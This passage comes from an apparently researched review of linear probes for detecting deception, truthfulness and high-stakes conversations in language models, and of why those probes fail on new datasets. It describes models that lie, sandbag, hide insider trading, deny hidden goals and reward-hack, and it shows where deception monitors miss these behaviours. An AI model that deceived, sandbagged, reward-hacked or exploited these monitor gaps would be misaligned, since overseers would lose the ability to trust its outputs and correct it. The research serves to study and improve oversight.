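The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data, before the sigmoid function. Over that data, aᵀΣb is the covariance between the scores a · x and b · x, and aᵀΣa and bᵀΣb are their variances. The cosine divides the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances, which is the definition of correlation.

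For example, suppose two features vary independently in the target data, with variances of 100 and 1. If the source-trained probe has weights (1, 3) and the target-trained probe has weights (1, −3), their plain cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that they are nearly opposites. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the first feature dominates both probes' scores. The two probes would mostly agree on this data.

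To see why the measure predicts transfer, suppose the target-trained probe separates the classes very well. Its scores then form two tight clusters, one for each label, and are almost a copy of the labels. The source-trained probe's correlation with those scores must then be close to its correlation r with the labels themselves. Let s be the gap between the source-trained probe's mean scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are equally large and the scores in each are normally distributed,

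r = s/√(4 + s²) and AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Both quantities rise with s and level off at similar rates, so when one is plotted against the other, the result is close to the straight line 0.5 + r/√π:

| Separation s | Correlation r | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
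| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Across pairs of training and test domains, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. A follow-up paper, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), derives the relation and also tests it on two smaller models, other layers, and probes for unrelated properties such as an author's gender. R² for the Mahalanobis cosine was at least 0.93 in all eight conditions, while for the plain cosine it fell as low as 0.06. The relation weakens when one class is much larger than the other, or when the reference probe is far from the best linear one. With a difference of class means as the reference, R² was 0.79.

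A developer cannot use this measure to forecast a failure. Estimating Σ takes only unlabelled target data, but training the reference probe takes target labels, and a developer who has those can measure the source-trained probe's AUROC directly. The follow-up suggests that training the reference probe without labels, for example by Contrast-Consistent Search, might remove this limit, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method mostly learned to detect the word "not".

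The high R² is also not evidence for a general truth direction, because the derivation holds for any two probes on suitable data, even if each domain has its own unrelated signal. The result does undermine the opposite argument, that near-perpendicular weight vectors show that models represent truth separately for each task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* itself found only a moderate correlation (0.59) between the plain cosine and transfer.

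### Isolating general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues then looked for the general and specific directions themselves. Their first method repeatedly trains a probe and erases what it found. After training a probe with weights w on all domains together, they remove the component along w from every activation,

x′ = x − (w · x / |w|²) w,

and train a new probe on what remains. The first direction they found in this way was between 85% accurate, on logical statements, and 100% accurate, on insider trading. The next four also worked well in every domain. They went on to erase directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and finally trained probes on each domain separately. These last probes were still accurate in their own domains but close to chance everywhere else.

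The "general" directions could be only sums of domain-specific ones, a possibility Ying and colleagues raise themselves. If each domain has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, a probe trained on every domain can learn the sum of these directions. That sum will separate true from false statements in each domain even though the domains share no direction.

The repeated erasures count against the simplest version of the sceptic's view, in which each domain has exactly one private direction, all are equally strong, and the first direction erased is their sum. Erasing that sum would leave gaps between the class means that cancel out across domains, so any further direction that ranked statements correctly in one domain would rank them in reverse in another. The second to fifth directions would therefore have failed in at least one domain, but they did not fail in any. The sceptic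 can reply that each domain has several private directions, enough to build several sums, and Ying and colleagues found several for each domain.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence of sharing. Ying and colleagues erased all the linearly readable information about one type of truth and retrained the probes for the other types. The retrained probes still worked perfectly in their own domains, so the erased information was not necessary there. However, they now transferred well to some domains and failed completely on others, and which ones failed depended on the type of truth erased. If every domain used only private directions, there would have been no transfer to lose, and if all domains relied on a single general direction, erasing it would have damaged them all. When the researchers fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, it assigned most of the capacity to directions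 shared by three to six domains, which suggests that most of the signal that transfers is common to some domains but not all.

The general directions also seem to matter less to the model's behaviour. Ying and colleagues added various directions to Llama-3.1-8B's internal computation and measured the difference in log-probability between correct and wrong answers to factual questions. Specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. This would make sense if the general direction is a sum that the probe assembles and the model never uses. However, the test puts the general direction at a little disadvantage, because every question was factual and the general direction had to cover sycophancy as well. A probe used only for monitoring may not need a direction that influences the model's answers, as long as the direction keeps tracking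 the label.

### Base and chat models

How far a signal generalises also depends on the model's training. Developers turn a base model, which only predicts text, into a chat model by training it further on instructions and human preferences. Ying and colleagues trained probes on all of their five types of truth except ethics, and tested them on sycophantic lies in both versions of each model. For the 70B Llama model, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8B model, it was 0.74 and 0.59.

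They conclude that post-training moves sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods in activation space, and suggest this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. In two Qwen models, the pattern appeared only when the probe was trained with a much stronger penalty on large weights, so part of the apparent distance between two kinds of lie can come from how the probe is trained. But even in the base models, probes trained without examples of sycophancy detected it poorly.

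### Choosing components that transfer

If the source data contain a transferable direction, the practical problem is finding it. Yoo and Skapars tried to find one in Llama-3.1-8B, using the 231 clearly labelled responses in the Roleplaying dataset as the source data.

Yoo and Skapars first broke the source activations into principal components. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. They kept the first 100 components and expressed the target activations in terms of them. Probes trained on target labels in this form reached 0.869 on Sandbagging and at least 0.936 on the two insider-trading datasets, so the 100 components retained most of the relevant information.

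They then searched for a subset of components that would transfer. Starting with none, they tried adding each component in turn. Each time, they trained a probe on the source labels, using only that component and those already chosen, and measured its AUROC on labelled target examples. They kept the component that raised the AUROC most and repeated the process until no addition raised it by more than 0.001. They used the target labels to choose the components but only the source labels to train the probe's weights. To limit overfitting, they tested each probe on a held-out fifth of the target data.

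On average, the search kept 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 14 for Sandbagging and 8 for Insider Trading Confirm, and the resulting probes did nearly as well as target-trained ones. Taking the same number of components in order of variance worked much less well on the two harder datasets, Insider Trading Report and Sandbagging. Taking the components that the ordinary source-trained probe weighted most heavily also worked much less well there, transferring no better than the full activations.

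The components that best separated the target classes were not reliable either. A probe restricted to them did well on Insider Trading Report but worse than chance on Sandbagging. One explanation is that a component can separate the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions. Role-played lies might score high on a component while deliberate underperformance scores low, so a probe trained on role-play would give that component the wrong sign for Sandbagging. A component transfers only if it separates the classes in the same direction in both datasets. A search that trains on one dataset and tests on the other selects for such components.

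This search needs target labels, so Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that doesn't. For each of the 100 components, they gave a language model the eight source responses with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The language model described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how likely that difference was to carry over to other kinds of deception. No component scored above 6. They ran the rating twice and trained a probe on the 19 components that scored 6 both times.

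| Components available to the source-trained probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by the language model, no target labels | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen by search, with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's choices closed 78% of the gap between the full activations and the search on Insider Trading Report, but only 25% on Sandbagging. A probe trained on the 81 rejected components did worse on every target than one trained on the 19 selected components, so the ratings were informative. The results on the third dataset, Insider Trading Confirm, are weak evidence either way because the ordinary probe already did well there.

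These results support the claim that training misses usable directions, at least for one model and one source dataset. They are weaker evidence for a single general direction, because the search ran separately for each target and selected only five components for more than one target. Role-play may share one set of features with insider trading and a largely different set with sandbagging. The language model, which had to choose one set for all targets in advance, did much better on one of these two targets than on the other.

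Restricting a probe to a few directions can also help when no one judges what those directions mean. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes that used all 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2-7B's activations had an AUROC of 0.50 on the science questions in SciQ and 0.47 on CommonsenseQA. Reducing the activations to the five directions most closely associated with the TruthfulQA labels before training raised these scores to 0.64 and 0.61. The reduction used no information about the target datasets, but it recovered only part of the performance lost on them.

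### Joint training and domains left out of it

The most obvious objection to Ying and colleagues' main result is that joint training works because the probe has seen labels from every domain on which they test it. The result shows that one direction can fit all the domains at once. This is not very difficult in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a sum of directions specific to each domain could do this. In deployment, a developer wants to detect kinds of deception that are missing from the training data, so a fair test has to leave the target domain out of joint training.

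Cho and colleagues ran this test for factual correctness. They trained each probe on three datasets and tested it on a fourth. The table gives average scores over SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, a dataset of factual claims. The last column gives the average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset, with slightly different settings.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained jointly, test dataset left out | Trained on the test dataset |
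|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 (three sizes) | 0.50–0.51 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.68–0.73 |

With Qwen2-7B, a probe that had seen no labels from the test dataset did nearly as well as one trained on it. This is the best answer to the objection that a jointly trained probe only sums directions private to each dataset, because such a sum would not include the test dataset's direction. The probe must have found something the datasets share. Joint training also gave it more examples, so the variety of the data may not fully explain the result.

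The GPT-2 results count against this view. Probes trained on each test dataset found some signal, but jointly trained probes found almost none that transferred. Cho and colleagues cannot say whether this is because the GPT-2 models are small or because they are the only ones in the comparison without instruction tuning.

The left-out datasets also closely resembled the training data. All of them contain correct and incorrect factual answers or claims, written by people rather than by the model. Cho and colleagues excluded a fifth dataset, HaluEval, from the averages because its format is so different. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while probes trained on HaluEval scored about 0.98 or more. Surface cues may explain much of that near-perfect score, but deployed probes are likely to encounter new formats too.

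When the left-out domain is less closely related, the results are worse. For example, Ying and colleagues trained probes on four types of truth and got an AUROC of only 0.62 on sycophantic lies in the 70B chat model. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained five probe designs, leaving out one dataset at a time. One design still averaged an AUROC of 0.844 on the left-out datasets, but on several of them every design failed badly at a common threshold. Much larger training sets may give better results. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 28 families of falsehoods and reached an AUROC of 0.987 on sabotage by AI agents, which was not in the training data.

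Researchers draw different practical lessons from this. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data possible, but warn that a new kind of deception may still escape detection. Natarajan and colleagues think that kinds of deception differ too much for one probe to detect them all, so developers should train a separate probe for each.

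## The view that one label covers several different properties

Natarajan and colleagues argue that the label "deceptive" covers several properties. A model can state a falsehood, leave out an important fact, pretend not to know something or follow an instruction to mislead, and researchers may label any of these as deception. "Harmful" is just as broad and can describe a request for bomb-making instructions, an insult or dangerous medical advice. On this view, a probe may fail on a new dataset because the new labels describe a different property, even though it still detects exactly what its training labels described.

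This is a form of concept shift, which is a different problem from a surface cue. A developer could remove a surface cue from the training data without changing what the label means. Here the training label describes a real property, but the same label describes a different property in the target data, so collecting more examples under the same labelling rule would not help.

### Two labels that agree in training

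Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives an exact version of the argument. A prompt tells a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model has to report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite answer. In conversations with an ally, the true bit is always the same as the answer the task requires. A developer who trains a probe only on these conversations could call it a truth probe or a required-answer probe, and its weights would be identical either way. In conversations with a rival, the two labels are opposites. Whenever the probe ranks a pair of examples correctly for one label, it ranks them wrongly for the other, so

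AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the required answer = 1.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this game until it answered falsely in every test with a rival. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 as a truth detector, and therefore 0.994 as a detector of the required answer. A probe trained on labelled conversations with allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the truth at the same layer, so the 0.006 doesn't by itself show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, however, and it may only be reading a retained copy of the bit, which the prompt states.

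The training labels do not determine which property a probe detects. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and probes trained on their ally conversations scored 0.815 and 0.969 at detecting the truth. Jayabahu also compared two probes for Llama-3.1-8B whose training data differed only in the wording of the system prompt. Both classified new ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

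Instruction pairs have a similar ambiguity. In the Apollo recipe, researchers insert the response themselves, so the label records whether the prompt asked for dishonesty and says nothing about whether the model lied. Suppose the model instead writes its own responses, half of them under each instruction. If it lies at rate d_h under the honest instruction and d_d under the dishonest one, the label "told to be dishonest" agrees with the label "lied" in a share of cases equal to

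½[(1 − d_h) + d_d].

If a model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 70% of the time when told to be dishonest, and the two instructions are equally common, its behavior matches the instruction in 82.5% of cases. A probe that detected the instruction perfectly would be wrong about lying in the other 17.5%.

### Sixteen kinds of deception

If the instruction determines what a probe detects, changing the instruction should affect the probe's performance more than other training choices do. Natarajan and colleagues tested this by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, sets of facts, layers and token selections. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

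These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. For example, they compared only three layers, and a wider range might have explained more. Jayabahu points out that all the probes scored the same fixed texts, so the 70.6% describes differences between trained probes, not in how the model represents the test data.

Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception from a published taxonomy, including white lies, evasion and forgery. For concealment, the honest instruction asks the model to be open about the basis for its claims, and the dishonest one tells it to hide how it knows things. They also wrote pairs that phrase the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in other ways. These are the average results on ten datasets of the model's own responses:

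| Instruction pair | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's original pair | 0.689 | |
| One pair for all datasets, chosen on 150 validation examples | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| The best of the 16 kinds for each dataset, chosen on the test results | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The largest gain was on lies told under pressure about well-known facts, where AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. The best pair for this dataset contrasted telling an inconvenient truth with giving a more convenient answer. On Sandbagging, a pair about concealment raised AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657. These probes still scored far below probes trained on the target data, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Matching the kind of deception therefore recovered only part of the lost performance.

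The gain of 0.108 overstates what a developer could achieve, because the researchers picked each winning probe on the same labelled examples they used to score it. Suppose all 16 probes had a true AUROC of 0.7. On a dataset the size of AI Liar, which has 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples, each measured AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.07. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 16 scores would average about 0.13 above the true value by chance. The actual inflation must be smaller, because the probes score the same texts and so make correlated errors, and because most of the datasets are larger.

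Natarajan and colleagues tested how far luck explained the choice of best probe by picking it on half of each dataset and ranking all 16 probes on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. The differences between probes are therefore partly real, but this procedure needs labelled target data, which a developer does not have for a kind of deception that has not yet appeared.

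A further experiment removed that requirement. The researchers generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds by telling the model to engage in or avoid that behaviour, in different words from the training instructions. The matching probe beat Apollo's pair on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked among the top three on eight, compared with about three expected by chance. Knowing the kind of deception in advance seems to help. However, the 16 names probably cover fewer than 16 properties, because probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85.

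The generated datasets are also easier than deployment in one respect, because every deceptive response in them came from an explicit instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares such responses with ones in which Llama-3.1-70B had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. The deception directions in the two settings partly overlap, with a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.01 by chance. A probe trained on instructed deception separated honest from deceptive responses in the uninstructed setting with an AUROC of 0.918.

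The ability to identify the kind of deception transferred much less well. Classifiers trained on instructed examples correctly labelled only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions, compared with 93% and 77% for classifiers trained on uninstructed examples. This is a problem for targeted probes that developers build from instructions, because the signal for a specific kind of deception may not carry over to real deception even if the general signal does.

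### Liars' Bench and false denials of knowledge

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) is designed to apply one definition of "lie" to different kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses generated by four open models: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B. A response counts as a lie if the model believes it is false, which excludes honest mistakes. The model's belief is taken to be the answer it gives consistently when it is not under pressure to lie.

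The benchmark's standard probe uses instruction pairs and reads layer 20 of Llama's 80 layers. Al Zami and colleagues list its AUROC on six of the seven datasets:

| Dataset | What the model does when it lies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself | 1.00 |
| Instructed Deception | Follows encouragement to state a falsehood about the world | 0.95 |
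| Insider Trading | Conceals its use of inside information | 0.93 |
| Gender-Secret | Denies knowing the user's gender, after fine-tuning to keep it secret | 0.45 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question it can answer | 0.41 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question it can answer | 0.12 |

In the seventh dataset, Soft-Trigger, a fine-tuned model answers falsely whenever a certain trigger appears.

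The probe works on the three datasets whose prompts encourage the model to deceive, and fails on the three where the model's tendency to lie comes from its training. This pattern fits the probe's training on instruction pairs, whose labels record which instruction the model was given. All six datasets define a lie the same way, so a consistent definition in the test data does not help a probe whose training labels described something else.

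The researchers built the lowest-scoring dataset by first confirming that the model could answer a question about, for example, biological weapons, and then asking whether it knew the answer. They counted a denial as a lie. Most of Llama's lies therefore contain "I do not know", but only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers do. A probe that gave higher scores to claims of hazardous knowledge than to denials of it would produce an AUROC as low as 0.12, even if it did not respond to lying.

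Moustafa and colleagues found the same inversion in Mistral. They trained five kinds of probe on fabrications, and all five scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on this dataset, both at an early layer and two thirds of the way through the model. They conclude that the model represents false denials under safety pressure in the opposite way to direct fabrications.

Results on Llama are evidence against a fixed opposition between the two kinds of lie. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe by the standard recipe at layer 40, and it ranked the false denials well, with an AUROC of 0.936. Much of that score reflects wording, since the AUROC fell to 0.779 among responses with the same sentence, "I do not know the answer", and some random directions reach 0.73 on those responses. The probe also flagged none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. The inversion therefore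 depends partly on the layer, but correcting it did not produce a usable detector.

Moustafa and colleagues also varied the kind of lie in the training data, using fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. No kind was best for every dataset. Training on omissions gave the best results on false denials of knowledge at both layers, which makes sense because omissions and false denials both involve withholding information. At the early layer, exaggerations were best for Convincing Game and fabrications for Harm-Pressure Choice. A mixture of all three was not the best for any dataset.

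The best layer also depended on the kind of lie. The linear probe trained on fabrication did better at the later layer on Convincing Game and Gender-Secret, but on Harm-Pressure Choice its AUROC fell from 0.64 at the early layer to 0.31 at the later one. Replacing Gemma-2-27B's activations with sparse autoencoder features made little difference, even though such features are supposed to separate concepts more cleanly. Moustafa and colleagues used only 1,000 training examples and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, so the exact rankings may be unreliable.

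### Deception in the context and in the answer

Bajwa and Poesio suggest a simpler distinction. In context-defined deception, an honest and a deceptive example contain the same answer, and only the context makes one deceptive. In content-defined deception, the context is the same and the answers differ. Instruction pairs are context-defined because the same statement is inserted under both instructions.

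Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes on instruction pairs with Llama-3.1-8B. Four of the five had an AUROC above 0.95 on AI Liar, which is also context-defined, but the best reached only 0.706 on Roleplaying, which is content-defined. In Roleplaying, the honest and deceptive answers both follow a prompt that gives the character a reason to lie, so a probe that detects whether the context calls for deception would give both a high score.

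Two datasets are too few to establish the explanation, especially when one has only 54 examples. The original Apollo probe also scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with Llama-3.3-70B, and Bajwa and Poesio think model size may explain the difference.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested more directly whether probes respond to the prompt or to the answer, using the 70B model. They had the model answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant, which gave correct answers, and as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They first scored each answer after the prompt that had produced it. They then scored both answers after the character's prompt, so that the true and false responses differed only in the answer.

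| What the probe's training labels recorded | Own prompts | Shared prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the prompt asked for dishonesty (Apollo's pairs) | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Whether the prompt asked for dishonesty and the model answered deceptively, read at its reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Whether a statement was true | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Whether a reply contradicted information in an unchanged prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |

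The first two probes were trained on data where the label can be predicted from the prompt alone, and both fell below chance when the answers shared a prompt. The other two were trained on data where the prompt provides no information about the label, and their scores hardly changed. This difference in training data does not fully explain the results, because an older probe trained on nearly the same pairs as Apollo's, but fitted by a different method, fell only from 0.921 to 0.824.

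These scores also depend on whose beliefs define a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues use the ordinary assistant's beliefs, because a user would receive the same false information regardless of why the model gives it. If they used the character's beliefs instead, every label under the shared prompt would flip, and the score of 0.328 would become 0.672.

Some deception probes may detect disobedience. In another of von Klinski and colleagues' tests, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets, which breaks the formatting rule, and a wrong answer appears in square brackets. Apollo's probe scored 0.170, and all but one of the other earlier probes also did worse than chance. Natarajan and colleagues saw something similar when a prompt told the model to act as Boeing's spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The probe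 trained on Apollo's pair flagged a truthful admission as deceptive, while the one trained on the pair for overt lies did not.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on true and false statements, plus questions with prompts that call for the wrong answer. In those added examples, the false answer follows the instruction, so the labels separate falsity from disobedience. The probe scored 0.980 on the characters' answers with their own prompts and 0.976 with a shared prompt. It also scored perfectly on the square-bracket test, but that is weaker evidence because the added training questions contain the same conflict between truth and obedience. A single probe can apparently work in many contexts if its training examples distinguish the intended property from others that could explain the labels.

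### Training for a named threat

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide which kind of deception worries it most, write instruction pairs for that kind, and test the probe on matching scenarios. They expect this to produce fewer false alarms but to miss deception outside the chosen category. Those misses could be serious, because an organisation can't target a kind of deception that no one has thought of, and a probe trained to detect concealment may fail to detect it.

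Running many targeted probes would cover more threats but also produce more false alarms. If 16 probes each flagged 1% of honest responses independently, together they would flag 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. To bring the total back to 1%, each probe would need a false-positive rate of about 0.06% and would then miss more deception. The increase in false alarms would be smaller if the probes' scores were correlated. Moustafa and colleagues propose a gate that sends each response to the relevant probe, but the gate would be another classifier that could fail on new data.

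The main reply to this view is that probes trained on several datasets together do well across many kinds of lie. When Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on all but one of Llama's datasets and tested them on the one left out, the average AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. Excluding false denials of knowledge raised the 0.850 average to 0.915.

Hollinsworth and colleagues report stronger results with their 28 families of falsehoods. In nearly all of their training examples, the conversation or common knowledge shows that the model's statement is false. The probes also detected lies that no reader could identify from the text. For example, the researchers asked models with a hidden goal whether they had various goals, and tested how well the probes distinguished false denials from true ones. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight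 models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. For false answers that Chinese models gave to politically sensitive questions, AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest.

This is good evidence that one probe can detect lies with very different motives, but weaker evidence that one probe can detect deception in general. That is because Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately targeted only statements that the model believes to be false. They left out misleading truths and did not try to detect an intention to deceive. Their success is compatible with the view that "deceptive" covers several properties, since they picked one of them and labelled it consistently.

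They also named the threat to some extent when they used the probes. After each action by an AI agent, they inserted a question and read the activations at the model's answer. In one set of tasks, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. In another set, with longer tasks, they had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" to avoid false alarms. The wording mattered much less for larger models. On the first set of tasks, it changed AUROC by at most 0.06 for Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more, but by up to 0.33 for the smallest one.

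Even this narrower target leaves open whose beliefs count. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with users of the free service. With business customers, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. With free users, it flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe's output matched that persona's belief, but an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have missed the goal.

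## The view that varied data and probe design make transfer good enough

Developers who build probes for products tend to treat distribution shift as an engineering problem. They list how deployment traffic will differ from the training data, collect training examples for the differences that are easy to cover, and design the probe to cope with the rest. They can tolerate some mistakes because a larger model can recheck the cases where the probe's output is least certain. This approach doesn't require them to decide whether models have one general direction for truth or whether "harmful" covers several properties. Its success depends on the error rate on each shift and on whether the developers have anticipated all the shifts that will occur.

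### Synthetic data for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tried to build variety into their training data. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes prompts, it relied on a few telltale words, so they split the work into steps. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same subject and kinds of people. It then wrote messages that someone in each situation might send to a language model, and the researchers varied the tone, length, style and language.

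In one pair about the environment, an anxious user asks how a coastal town can gather evidence against a chemical plant that is dumping waste, and an equally anxious teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project. Both prompts have the same topic and tone, so a probe cannot use these to predict the label.

GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and its confidence in that rating. The researchers dropped messages with stakes between 4 and 7 or confidence below 8. They also trained a classifier on word counts alone, identified the words it relied on most, and removed messages containing the worst of them. This left 8,000 messages, about 60% in English and the rest in Hindi, German and French. Probes trained on one tone, length, style or language worked about equally well on the others.

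Some word cues remained in the training data, and word counts alone can classify 88.9% of it correctly, using words such as "crisis" and "minor". The probe flagged a harmless question from someone who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". But a word-frequency classifier trained on the same data did far worse than the probe on new datasets, so the probe had learned more than word counts.

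### Six unseen datasets

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six existing datasets, five of them written by people. GPT-4o labelled the examples, and the researchers again removed ambiguous ones and balanced the classes.

| Dataset | Content | Test examples | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations that involve harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 |
| ToolACE | Model-written conversations in which an assistant uses tools | 734 | 804 |
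| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 785 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 |
| Aya Redteaming | Short prompts meant to elicit harmful output | 1,513 | 23 |

The synthetic messages average 99 tokens, while the test sets include much longer and much shorter texts. On Llama-3.3-70B, the attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 across the six datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. Probes on smaller models did nearly as well, with 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B.

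These are good results for a probe that had seen no real conversations, but the test was easier than deployment in some ways. GPT-4o wrote the training messages and labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may partly have learned how GPT-4o labels high stakes. The researchers checked 20 examples from each dataset by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of them and with one another on 78%. That suggests the labels are reasonable, although agreement with GPT-4o was only 75% on the Aya prompts. Removing ambiguous examples also raises the probe's score, but a deployed probe has to classify ambiguous conversations too.

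The researchers chose the probe design using development examples from four of the datasets and held out two, Aya Redteaming and Mental Health, completely. On Aya Redteaming, the probe beat every language-model monitor except those based on Llama-3.3-70B. On Mental Health, it did worse than nearly all of them, and the researchers do not know why the gap was so large. It flagged short posts there with no context, such as "What's the schedule?" On ToolACE, it missed cases where the stakes depended on the application. For example, a request for a stock price is routine in most settings but can be high-stakes when a financial company relies on the answer for trading.

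The probe was much better at ranking conversations than at detecting high-stakes ones under a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore conclude that the probe should not be used alone where a false flag would affect users. They also found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target dataset improved the probe.

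A change of language seems to be one of the easier shifts to cover. In a short project in early 2026, Wiryadi translated the test datasets into Indonesian, which was not among the training languages, and ran the probes without retraining them. Mean AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. Moving from synthetic to natural text reduced the probes' performance by 6 to 13%, several times the drop from translation. But the result may not hold for languages that the model handles badly. Balani and Panda's English-trained probe was nearly perfect in French but barely better than chance in Amharic.

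The company Goodfire has used simple synthetic data to detect reward hacking. A model reward-hacks when it earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem itself. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire researchers subtracted mean activations on simple code examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking. The direction also responded strongly to ordinary prose about gaming a measure, such as a passage on computer makers who design machines to do well in speed tests. Goodfire reports that its probes work well far beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors of the model's written reasoning miss.

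The prose examples suggest the direction is not limited to code. But they are only the texts that activate it most, so they can't be used to estimate how often a probe would miss reward hacking on a new task or flag honest work. False alarms matter less here than in a public chatbot. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs on three agent benchmarks, so even an imprecise probe would usually be right when it flagged a run.

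### Pooling rules

A developer can also change how a probe combines information from different tokens. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for doing this. In the table, sⱼ = w · xⱼ is the score of token j in a text with n tokens.

| Rule | Score for the text |
|---|---|
| Last token | sₙ |
| Mean | (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ |
| Maximum | maxⱼ sⱼ |
| Maximum of rolling means | The highest mean score of any 40 consecutive tokens |
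| Softmax | Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ, with aⱼ proportional to exp(sⱼ/5) |
| Attention | Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ, with aⱼ proportional to exp(q · xⱼ) |

In the last two rules, the weights aⱼ add up to 1. Softmax pooling gives more weight to tokens with high scores, so its result lies between the mean and the maximum. Attention pooling learns a second vector, q, that sets each token's weight independently of whether the token indicates high or low stakes.

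Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, and about equally well, while using only the last token consistently did badly. The researchers think this is because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. The two maximum-based rules came close to the best methods only on a medical dataset, where a few words may be enough to tell whether the stakes are high.

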